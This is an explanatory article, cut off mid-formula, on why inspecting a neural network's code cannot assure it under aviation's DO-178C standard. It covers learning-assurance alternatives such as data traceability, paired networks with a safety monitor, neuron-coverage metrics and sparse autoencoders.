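# Why neural networks cannot be assured by inspecting source code, and how learning assurance uses evidence about data and behaviour instead

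## How is safety-critical software assured, and what is a neural network?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces or set the dose of an infusion pump. Before it goes into service, its developer has to give a regulator good reason to trust it, and assurance is the planned, documented work that provides that reason. Since the early 1980s, people in aviation have done much of this work by reading the program, linking each part of it to a written requirement and testing it piece by piece. They have far less to read in a neural network, because its behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted on example data. Learning assurance is the attempt to justify confidence using the data, the training and the measured behaviour instead. It developed mainly in European aviation, against the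 background of aviation's existing rules for ordinary software.

Those rules centre on DO-178C, a standard that the American organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982 and describes the current version, finished in 2011, as an update of DO-178B, the thorough rewrite of 1992. Explanations written for DO-178B therefore still hold for most of what follows. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises the standard as an accepted way to comply. The standard is not law, and a company may propose another way if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

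### One requirement, from sentence to machine

In an invented example, the engineers responsible for a whole aircraft decide that it needs a warning that sounds when it is too close to the ground, and they assign part of the job to software. The software team then writes a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. In this case, the software must sound the warning when the height above ground is below 500 feet or when the crew presses the test button.

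A low-level requirement adds enough detail for a programmer to work from it directly. Here it might be: every 50 milliseconds, read the height and the button; switch the warning signal on if the height is less than 500 or the button is down; otherwise switch it off. The programmer turns this into source code, for instance in the language Ada:

```
Warn := False;
if Height < 500 or Test_Pressed then
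   Warn := True;
end if;
```

A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions, called executable object code in the standard, and the team loads them into the onboard computer.

Each of these translations can introduce a mistake, so reviewers check them all. They compare each level of requirements with the level above it, and the code with the low-level requirements. They look for slips, such as metres where the author meant feet. They also look for omissions. In the example, neither requirement covers a height sensor that delivers no reading. For more critical software, someone other than the author has to do some of this checking.

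Testers then run the machine instructions. They write their tests from the requirements, never from the code. For example, they check that the warning sounds at 499 feet and stays silent at 500 when the button is untouched. The standard also calls for robustness tests, which feed in absurd or missing values. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) relay the reason for starting from requirements in a NASA guide, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*: a tester who starts from the code tends to take whatever it does as correct, and cannot notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

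Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) summarise the traceability rule in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*: developers must be able to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines and the results of those tests. They can follow these links forward from the 500-foot requirement to see whether any code implements it, or backward from a line of code to see why it exists. Any line that doesn't trace back to a requirement needs an explanation.

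### Structural coverage

Software can pass every requirements-based test and still contain code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer added a branch that silences the warning during maintenance and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions the branch, so no test enters it. Structural coverage analysis exists largely to catch this. The team records which parts of the code its tests have exercised, then accounts for the rest. An unexercised part may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. A test written from the code just to exercise that part does not count.

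DO-178C uses three measures of increasing strength, and the warning code is enough to show how they differ.

Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Here, a single test at 400 feet with the button pressed is enough. But if the programmer had typed "and" where the requirement has "or", the test would still pass because the warning would still sound.

Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false during testing. Two tests, one at 400 feet and one at 900 feet, achieve that with the button not pressed in either. A program that ignored the button would also pass both tests.

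Modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, closes that hole: the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Three tests suffice:

| Height | Test button | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | not pressed | sounds |
| 900 feet | pressed | sounds |
| 900 feet | not pressed | silent |

Between the top row and the bottom row only the height differs, and between the lower two rows only the button does.

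Testing every combination of inputs would be stronger still, but the number of tests doubles with each added input. For a decision with *n* inputs, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ for all combinations. Hayhurst and colleagues report real avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. With 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing all combinations takes about 69 billion, or about 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

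MC/DC also pushes teams to write detailed requirements, as John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). The tests come from the requirements, but coverage is measured on the code, so a team can reach full coverage only if its requirements are about as detailed as the program's branching.

### Assurance levels and the billion-hour figure

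How much of this work a developer must do depends on what could go wrong. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw describe how safety engineers first identify the failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, then classify each by severity and assign it a tolerable probability per flight hour. The software then receives a level from A to E, based on the most severe failure condition its failure could lead to.

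In the table below, the severities and rates come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The counts of objectives, the separate things a developer must show, come from a talk by Rushby in *Explaining Certification*.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Tolerable rate of that condition, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage required |
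|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | statement and decision |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | statement |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less | 26 | none |
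| E | No safety effect | no limit | none | none |

The best-known number in the field is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. It is the maximum probability allowed for each catastrophic failure condition of a system, averaged over the life of all aircraft of a type. Rushby reconstructs its origin. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are a hundred such conditions per aircraft. For none of them to be likely in those ten million hours, each must have a probability of about one in a billion per hour. Modern fleets are much larger, but the number is still used. The FAA treats it as an aid to judgement and also requires that no single failure be catastrophic.

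Engineers can work towards such a number for pumps and circuit boards because these parts wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out; it fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake that has been in the requirements or code from the start. *Introduction to DO-178C*, published by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, states that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Aviation therefore relies on development assurance instead of assigning software a failure probability. The FAA defines development assurance as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Its guidance allows this approach where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical. Level A software receives the most rigorous checks, but nobody has measured its failure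 rate at one per billion hours.

The tolerable rates are about how often things fail, while the 71 objectives are about whether the software is correct. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should lead to a lower rate of failure, a problem Rushby calls a conundrum. Rushby's preferred answer is that the extra work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it contains no fault that could ever cause a safety failure. Only imperfect software can fail, so the chance of failure cannot exceed the chance of imperfection. The argument is reasonable, but the probability of perfection is a degree of belief, and DO-178C does not state the argument.

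The track record is better support. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, though he gave some of the credit to the industry's caution and its habit of investigating every accident. The record has since become harder to interpret. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The code met its specification, but the specification was unsafe. Checking code against requirements offers little protection against flaws in the requirements themselves, where Rushby had already noted that most software errors start.

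### What a neural network is

The 500-foot rule suits an ordinary program because a person can write it down. Engineers use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write such a rule, such as recognising a runway from the pixels of a camera image taken in rain.

A network consists of many small units, each of which does one sum. The unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds the results together and adds a constant, the bias:

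*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Biases behave like weights for most purposes, and the term "the weights" usually covers both. The unit then applies a simple function to *z*. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

A single unit can perform part of the warning function. Its only input is the height in hundreds of feet, with a weight of −1 and a bias of 5. At 400 feet the sum is 5 − 4 = 1, and the output is 1. At 900 feet the sum is 5 − 9 = −4, and ReLU makes the output 0. The output is above zero exactly when the aircraft is below 500 feet. The reason is easy to see because a person chose the weight and bias for that purpose.

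Neural networks arrange their units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. In a runway detector, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last might output the positions of the runway's corners. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without ReLU or a similar function, a hundred layers could do no more than one. With ReLU, the network can respond differently in different regions of its input. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, need fewer because they apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture.

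These weights start as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them, so nobody picks them by hand. The developers collect examples with known answers, such as photographs on which someone has marked the runway. A training program runs the network on some of these examples, measures the error and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

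A network with a single weight can illustrate one training step. Suppose the network computes *w* × *x*, with *w* = 2.5, and the training example is *x* = 2 with the correct answer 6. The output is 5 and the squared error is 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (5 − 6) × 2 = −4, so increasing *w* reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 2.5 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.7. The output becomes 5.4, and the squared error falls to 0.36.

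A network with enough weights can come close to memorising its examples, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it will perform well on new ones. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare versions of the network, for instance with more layers or a different step size. The best of fifty versions may have been partly lucky, so its validation score tends to overstate its performance. Developers measure the final choice on a third set, the test set, which Durand and colleagues want a quality or certification team to keep hidden from them. All three sets should represent the conditions in which the product will operate.

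Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, distinguish networks that keep adjusting their weights in operation from those that train during development and then stay frozen. Like Durand and colleagues, they consider only frozen networks, because a network that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one that was checked. Running a network on new inputs is called inference, and engineers usually convert the trained model into an inference model, a version that fits the on-board computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. The program that does the arithmetic is short and repetitive, and the network's ability to detect runways comes almost entirely from its weights, so checks designed for source code are much less effective on it.

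The models that Durand and colleagues have in mind, for tasks such as camera-based landing, often contain millions of parameters (weights and biases). Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and AI agents, are many thousands of times larger. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

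## What does reading a neural network's code show, and what does it miss?

A network with two units is small enough to read in full. It takes one number, *x*, and has no biases:

*f*(*x*) = *v*₁ ReLU(*w*₁*x*) + *v*₂ ReLU(*w*₂*x*)

Set *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1. The first unit is then active only for positive inputs and the second only for negative ones, whose sign it reverses. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both 1, the network computes |*x*|, the size of *x* without its sign. If *v*₂ is −1 instead, it computes *x* itself. One program serves for both:

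```
function ReLU (Z : Float) return Float is
begin
   if Z > 0.0 then
      return Z;
   else
      return 0.0;
   end if;
end ReLU;

function F (X : Float) return Float is
begin
   return V1 * ReLU (W1 * X) + V2 * ReLU (W2 * X);
end F;
```

The four weights are loaded from a separate file, so the two networks have identical code. Suppose *x* is an aircraft's distance in metres to the right of the runway's centreline, negative on the left, and an autopilot steers by the network's output. When the aircraft is three metres to the left, one network outputs −3 and the autopilot steers right, back towards the centreline. The other outputs 3, and the autopilot steers further left, towards the runway's edge.

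Both networks return 3 at *x* = 3, so a test there does not reveal the difference. The first unit's sum is 3, which takes the program through the first branch of ReLU, and the second unit's sum is −3, which takes it through the other. This one test therefore runs every statement and takes the only decision both ways. Because that decision contains a single condition, the test even satisfies MC/DC, the measure reserved for level A.

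Anything a reviewer establishes from this code alone is true of both the right network and the wrong one, and of any other choice of the four weights, including random numbers. The same holds for a runway detector with millions of weights. Its code is just as correct before training, when the network cannot detect anything. With four weights, the reviewer can read the weights from the file and work out the function by hand. The next section considers whether anyone can do something similar for a large network.

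A reviewer can confirm from the code that the multiplications and additions are right and that the program never reads past the end of an array. Timing is often easier to check than in ordinary software, because a typical network of fixed size does nearly the same arithmetic for every input. These properties matter for safety, but checking them doesn't show whether the network identifies a runway correctly.

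### Tracing weights to requirements

A team can draw DO-178C's links between requirements and code for a neural network, but they are nearly useless because the same code serves every requirement. The line that multiplies inputs by weights is used to detect signs both at dusk and in rain. Any difference in how the network handles the two conditions lies in the weights, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match those to particular functions. They conclude that a trained network cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives.

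Durand and colleagues explain why a neural network's weights differ from the numbers in ordinary control software. An engineer designing a yaw controller, which keeps an aircraft's nose from swinging sideways, derives its parameters from physics or from a requirement, whereas a network's weights come from examples. Different inputs activate different subsets of the weights, so nobody can trace one weight's effect through to the output. If a team adds foggy photographs to meet a new requirement about fog, training adjusts weights throughout the network rather than creating a separate block for fog.

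In ordinary software, the backward links help expose functions that nobody asked for, such as the forgotten maintenance branch in the ground-proximity warning. Unwanted behaviour in a neural network has no separate lines of code. If a network has learned to recognise signs partly by the grass behind them, that flaw is encoded in the same weights as the wanted behaviour. A survey, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), concludes that traceability can no longer demonstrate that an implementation is complete. It adds that learning can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual activities neither measure nor prevent.

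### Coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is the other defence against unrequested functions, but a neural network's code can be fully covered with very little testing. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result from the 2017 testing project DeepXplore, in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code.

In ordinary software, branches separate the cases that a programmer thought of. A network's program runs the same loops over its weights whatever the image contains, and even ReLU can be written as a maximum, without a branch. Full coverage still rules out forgotten code in the program around the network, but it is no evidence that the tests have exercised the network's different ways of responding. In the two-unit example, half of the number line remained untested.

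A team can therefore meet the coverage objective without achieving its purpose, which makes this failure easier to overlook than the loss of traceability. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that the objective can be met but ask for additional activities to find unintended functions. Researchers have tried counting active units instead of executed lines, and the next section covers their results.

### Requirements on pixels

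Even with a perfect tool for reading a network's weights, reviewers would need something to compare the weights with. In ordinary software, they compare the code with low-level requirements, but nobody knows how to write those requirements for a task such as recognising a runway.

A system for reading airport signs, designed as a test case in Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, shows the difficulty. The network had to find signs 10 to 30 pixels high, with red or yellow backgrounds, in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. It had to handle at least three signs in one image, finish within 100 milliseconds and reach an average precision above 95%. These requirements describe the result, but the next level down would have to state which combinations of 49,152 brightness values make up a sign. A rule such as "a yellow rectangle with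 dark marks on it" also fits the back of a service truck and fails at dusk, when the yellow looks grey, and each exception added to the rule needs further exceptions.

The precision requirement also differs from the 500-foot rule, which applies every time, because it allows some errors. A network that misses 4% of signs meets a 95% requirement even if the signs it misses are all the ones that forbid entry to an active runway. Luettig and colleagues point out that safety engineers must then show that the remaining errors do not endanger the aircraft, including errors on inputs outside the data used for checking.

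Developers have examples instead of low-level requirements. Luettig and colleagues describe the data as replacing that layer, with written requirements above it for what the data must contain and how well the network must perform. This can work, but only with the written requirements. If the data set were the only specification, a network trained on mislabelled signs would meet it perfectly, and nobody could call the data wrong.

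### Training compared with compilation

Someone might reply that reviewers are reading the wrong document. Reviewers of conventional software check the source code and trust the compiler, rather than inspecting machine instructions one by one. On this view, a neural network's source code is its data and training script, training is the compiler, and the weights are the compiled output. Reviewers would then check the data and the script, and trust training to translate them into weights.

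The analogy fails because source code determines what the program must do for every input, whereas training data determine this only for the examples they contain. Two compilers may produce different instructions from the same program, but the language's definition fixes what both must compute, and training has no equivalent definition.

The two-unit network can illustrate this if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed at 1 and −1, *v*₁ and *v*₂ start at random values, and the training data are the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with the correct answers 1, 2 and 3. Training moves *v*₁ to 1. The second unit outputs zero for all three inputs, so the slope of the error with respect to *v*₂ is zero, and *v*₂ stays at its starting value. For the input −3, the trained network gives 1.2 if *v*₂ started at 0.4, and −2.1 if it started at −0.7. Both networks are perfect on the training data, but neither gives 3 or −3, the two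 answers a developer might have wanted.

One negative example would fix this case, but image data sets leave far larger gaps. With 256 brightness levels per value, there are more than 10 to the power of 118,000 possible images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the sign project's final simulated data set had 500. Networks usually perform much better on inputs between their examples than this comparison suggests, but the data alone do not determine how they do it.

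Hardware can also affect the result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In common double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Processors that split long sums into parallel parts may combine the parts in different orders. Over many thousands of training steps, such differences can grow until two runs end with noticeably different weights.

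Durand and colleagues therefore list what a team must record to repeat a training run: the data, the labels and how the team split them; the network's design and training settings; the starting weights and random seeds; and the hardware and exact software versions. Repeating a run exactly helps in finding faults, but it only reproduces the same network, including any faults it has. For certification, they ask only for the finished network and the hidden test set, and they want regulators to judge the network by its performance, much as regulators judge hardware.

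A companion standard, DO-330, sets out aviation's procedure for trusting tools. A team must qualify a tool, by gathering evidence that it works correctly, if the tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. According to Luettig and colleagues, an ordinary project has few such tools, while machine learning adds programs for managing data, training, validation and conversion. Some of these do not fit the standard's categories. For example, a data-management tool neither writes any part of the product nor performs any checks, but it holds the data that determine the product's behaviour. Teams usually avoid having to qualify a tool by verifying its output, but Luettig and colleagues call this futile with thousands of data sets unless another qualified tool does the checking.

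### The industry's statement of concerns

Aviation's standards bodies reached a similar conclusion. In 2019, EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International formed a joint committee on AI, with members from industry, public authorities and universities. On 30 April 2021 it published a review as both SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *ER-022*. The review compares existing standards for airborne and ground systems, software and hardware with the way engineers usually develop machine learning. EUROCAE describes it as an analysis of how and why those standards "cannot be reliably used". According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, in *Aviation Week*, the review concluded that the standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry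 will have to develop new means of compliance.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, summarises the committee's reasons. Existing standards assume that engineers work from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, but machine learning works from data. The standards also assume that people design software for other people to understand and audit, but people cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model. Finally, they assume that source code traces to functional requirements, but a low-level design developed by a machine does not directly trace to what the function needs.

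The gap in the existing standards is limited to the learned component. The committee is keeping the system-level standards, and DO-178C for the ordinary software around the network, and is writing a new standard for the learned component. Dmitriev and colleagues also found that planning, configuration management and quality assurance carry over almost unchanged, because a team can control versions of a data set as it controls versions of code.

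### Scripts and parameter tables

Reading the code can reveal some faults that would ruin the results of a sound network. A careful reader may spot a script that swaps the red and blue channels of every image, or an onboard program that resizes pictures differently from the training program. Dmitriev and colleagues found a similar fault when they investigated why their sign detector was failing tests. The setup that generated the simulated images had placed the boxes marking the signs imprecisely, and this was one of the two most common causes of failure. The failed tests also led the team to the other, a shortage of training images for particular conditions, which no reading of the code would have revealed.

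Reviewing the scripts is therefore necessary, and it takes comparatively little work because the code is short and DO-178C already covers the software that runs on the aircraft. But a network trained with a flawless script can still fail in fog.

Conventional software also keeps numbers outside its code. Engine controllers and navigation systems load tables and databases, which DO-178C covers in its rules for parameter data items. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating a network's weights the same way but decided against it, because the standard requires the team to verify all behaviour that results from a table's contents. That is practical for a short configuration table, but they judge it impossible for a large network.

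Weights also differ from table entries in what each number means. An entry in a table of engine thrust might be the thrust at 10,000 feet. An engineer can check it against a measurement, and an error in it affects only results near 10,000 feet. A weight has no such meaning by itself, and changing it can alter the output for widely different inputs.

Luettig and colleagues treated weights as parameter data, a category in the standard, in a system that identifies which lamp or other device someone has plugged into an aircraft's electronics. The system measures how voltage varies with current, and a network with a single hidden layer, small enough to fit in a megabyte of memory, picks one of four LED colours. An export script converts the weights into a table in the C language, and the team tested the converted network on a PC and then on the aircraft hardware. The conversion was sound, and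 the network got every LED in the training and validation data right. With artificially aged LEDs it was right 83.3% of the time. The team found its worst fault only by testing it on kinds of device that were not in its training data. When they connected motors, or nothing at all, the network labelled every case as an LED, mostly with 100% confidence, so they had to add a second network to reject unfamiliar devices.

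### The runway sign classifier

The most serious challenge to the claim that existing standards fail comes from Dmitriev, Schumann, Holzapfel and later co-authors, who went through DO-178C objective by objective, first on paper and then with the airport-sign system. The system is a hypothetical product that is not part of any aircraft project, but they built and tested its networks.

Dmitriev and colleagues began with level D of DO-178C. In their proposed workflow, training takes place before the software project starts. The software team receives the trained network and treats it as the low-level requirements, in effect an instruction to carry out these calculations with these weights. Programmers can write code from those requirements and check it against them. The workflow borrows from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for software developed from executable models.

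This does not establish whether the network itself meets the high-level requirements. At level D, the team only has to test the finished program to show that it does. The standard already treats software at this level largely as a black box, with no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage. The team can therefore legitimately comply with the standard despite the loss of traceability.

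To try it out, Dmitriev and colleagues built a version that reads signs aloud to a taxiing pilot, who can still see them. They generated images of four airports in a flight simulator and kept 500, of which 55% went into the training set, 15% into the validation set and 30% into the test set. They added about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. These were their substitutes for the usual documents and checks:

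- They counted the training set as part of the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed it for accuracy and consistency.
- They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they tested, so that a reviewer could see whether each requirement had a test.
- They ran robustness tests with poor light, low visibility and objects that carried text but were not signs.

Average precision on the simulated and real test images together exceeded 99%, against the required 95%, but this figure deserves some caution. The network first scored lower on the test images than on the validation images, so the team studied the failures, corrected the data and tested again. This was good engineering, but it turned the test set into a second validation set. The team's "precision" was also the share of real signs that the network found, so false alarms did not lower it. Only the robustness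 images without signs tested for false alarms.

Level C was harder to reach. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, worked out an approach that runs two networks side by side. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, applied it to a version of the system that can warn the crew or brake the aircraft when it is about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance. One network was the existing detector, written in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. A different person built the other in Python, with a different design and images from another simulator, X-Plane. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two networks' outputs and marks the result as invalid if they disagree. Under the group's reading of the standards, each network then needs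 to meet only level D for the whole system to count as level C.

The study analysed 23 objectives that level C adds to level D, leaving out those that machine learning hardly affects.

| Level C objectives | How Dmitriev and colleagues dealt with them |
|---|---|
| 14, among them that low-level requirements exist, are accurate and comply with the high-level ones | Counted the trained networks as the low-level requirements and tested them; colleagues reviewed the written requirements, network designs, test procedures and results |
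| 4 on testing the executable program against low-level requirements | Tested the network models only, and left the aircraft hardware to established methods |
| 4: tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, identifying any that have no such source, covering low-level requirements with tests, and statement coverage | Relied on the two different networks and the monitor |
| 1 on how parts of the program pass data and control to one another | Left to established methods |

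According to the study's summary, the architecture addresses five objectives, but the itemised list supports only four, which are the traceability and coverage objectives. The group found no way to trace the weights or measure coverage meaningfully, and argued instead that a second network and a monitor make up for the missing evidence.

The strength of that argument depends on whether the two networks make the same mistakes. The monitor requires them to agree on the type of sign and its position. It measures agreement on position by dividing the area their two boxes share by the total area the boxes cover. The group set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. At that setting, two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still count as agreeing, since they share a third of their total area. If both networks misread a sign in the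 same way, the monitor doesn't catch the error. The simulators, designs and programmers differed, but both data sets followed the same written list of three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, so a condition missing from the list could be missing from both. Luettig and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved that learned components can stay independent enough to combine levels in this way.

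The group did extend traceability to the data. Its software links each image to the written conditions it represents, and one of its printouts lists 228 images in fair weather and 48 in snow. A reviewer can see from this that the data include few images of snow. But the links end at the images, so they do not show what either network learned from the 48 snow images.

The study did not attempt levels A and B, which would apply to a version that steers an aircraft without a pilot. A single test can satisfy even MC/DC on a network's code, so the stricter coverage measures are not the obstacle. The obstacle is the objectives for low-level requirements. The group's solution for level C uses a second network to lower the requirement on each network by one level, to D, where those objectives no longer apply. The same step down from level B would leave each network at C, where the objectives apply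 in full and the second network has already been used to justify the lower level. At levels A and B, the standard also requires someone independent of the author to verify, among other things, that low-level requirements are accurate and comply with the high-level ones. When the low-level requirements are a trained network, an independent reviewer can rerun the tests but is no better able than the author to read the weights.

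Later work has mostly stayed within the same range. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) covers only low-criticality applications, and the joint committee's 2025 draft standard stops at level C. For the higher levels, Dmitriev and colleagues listed methods they were still evaluating: new coverage measures based on a network's units, large numbers of simulated scenarios, and monitors that detect abnormal conditions during operation. The version for aircraft that taxi themselves was still future work in 2023.

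## Can the weights be inspected instead?

A frozen network's weights and short program determine everything it does, so a reviewer with both has, in principle, all there is to inspect. But it is hard to turn millions of numbers into a statement the reviewer could use, such as "these weights recognise red signs". Researchers in software testing began with the easier task of counting how much of a network the tests had exercised.

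### Counting active units

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a counterpart to the coverage measures for code. "Neuron" is the usual name for a unit. A neuron counts as activated if its output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test, and

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons in the network

In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. The measure can find gaps that code coverage misses. In the two-unit network above, a test at *x* = 3 activates only one unit, so neuron coverage stays at 50% until someone tests a negative input.

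Their tool also generates tests. It starts from an ordinary picture and several networks trained for the same task, then changes the pixels until the networks disagree and inactive neurons become active. It uses slopes to choose the changes, as training does, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the tool can detect an error without anyone labelling the new picture.

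Pei and colleagues use the example of a clown's face to show why such tests are needed. Red noses are rare, so ordinary testing might never reveal that a network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Full neuron coverage would not guarantee finding this error either, because it counts each neuron separately. A red car activates the neuron for "red" and a pale face activates the neuron for "nose", so two ordinary pictures cover both neurons without showing the network a red nose.

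Requiring tests to cover every combination of active and inactive units would close that gap, but a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares measures between these extremes, including a version of MC/DC that tests how neurons in one layer affect neurons in the next.

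Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang et al., 2020) gives an example of six neurons with outputs scaled to between 0 and 1. One test covers four of the six (67%) at a threshold of 0, but only one (17%) at a threshold of 0.75. No product requirement determines which threshold to use.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then checked whether raising coverage produces better tests. They used adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause an error, and added a term that pushed the attacks towards higher coverage. This produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks that read digits, classify photographs or steer cars. Higher coverage was strongly correlated with more successful attacks in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and in 33 it was correlated with fewer. Higher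 coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

Some newer measures don't use a threshold. One of the best known, NLC (2023), calculates how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the tests, and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a measure can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10 for a neuron, the variance is 100. Two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, lower it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by counting only tests that raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

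*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models. Inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures respond mainly to novelty. In most of the 33 configurations, the measures tracked how varied a test set was. A team can therefore take low coverage as a sign that its tests are too similar, but it cannot infer much from high coverage about whether they would find a fault.

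Even the negative results come mostly from tests using adversarial attacks. Developers also make mistakes in the network's design or training settings, and Kim and colleagues note that researchers still lack a comprehensive benchmark of real faults. Without one, nobody can say how well any of these measures predicts the faults that matter in a product.

### Tracing requirements to neurons

Coverage treats all neurons alike, whatever they respond to. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) proposes identifying what each neuron does, replacing the links between requirements and code with links between neurons and features. A feature is a condition that activates the neuron, such as a vehicle on the left. A reviewer could then look for neurons without a purpose, much as reviewers look for unexplained lines of code.

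Their case study was a network with 84 inputs that suggests lane and speed changes on a motorway. They found that the available techniques could only partly achieve this kind of understanding.

Diehl took a more sceptical view in a later paper with Aravantinos, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They accept that software could list the training examples that most influenced each weight, but consider the list useless to a reviewer, who would still not understand what the weight does. They would rather trace the engineers' decisions by linking each new version of the network to the previous version and to the measured improvement that justified the change.

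This would let a reviewer see why a network has twelve layers instead of ten. But it is a record of the development, so the reviewer could not learn from it what the layers compute. Aravantinos and Diehl also admit that developers could cheat by submitting only the last version and claiming it was their first attempt.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neuron-level traceability fails partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A single number can represent two features if they rarely occur together. Suppose a network stores the strength of red minus the strength of yellow in one value, *h*. When only one colour is present, ReLU(*h*) recovers the red and ReLU(−*h*) recovers the yellow. When both are equally strong, *h* is zero, just as it is when neither is present.

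Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its weights and internal values. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to undo superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the method and its failures.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. Researchers run the network on a large number of inputs and record the layer's outputs each time as a list of 1,000 numbers, *h*. They then train a separate small network that turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, with perhaps 16,000 entries, and tries to rebuild *h* from it:

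*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of biases. Training adjusts all four to make the following sum small:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … )

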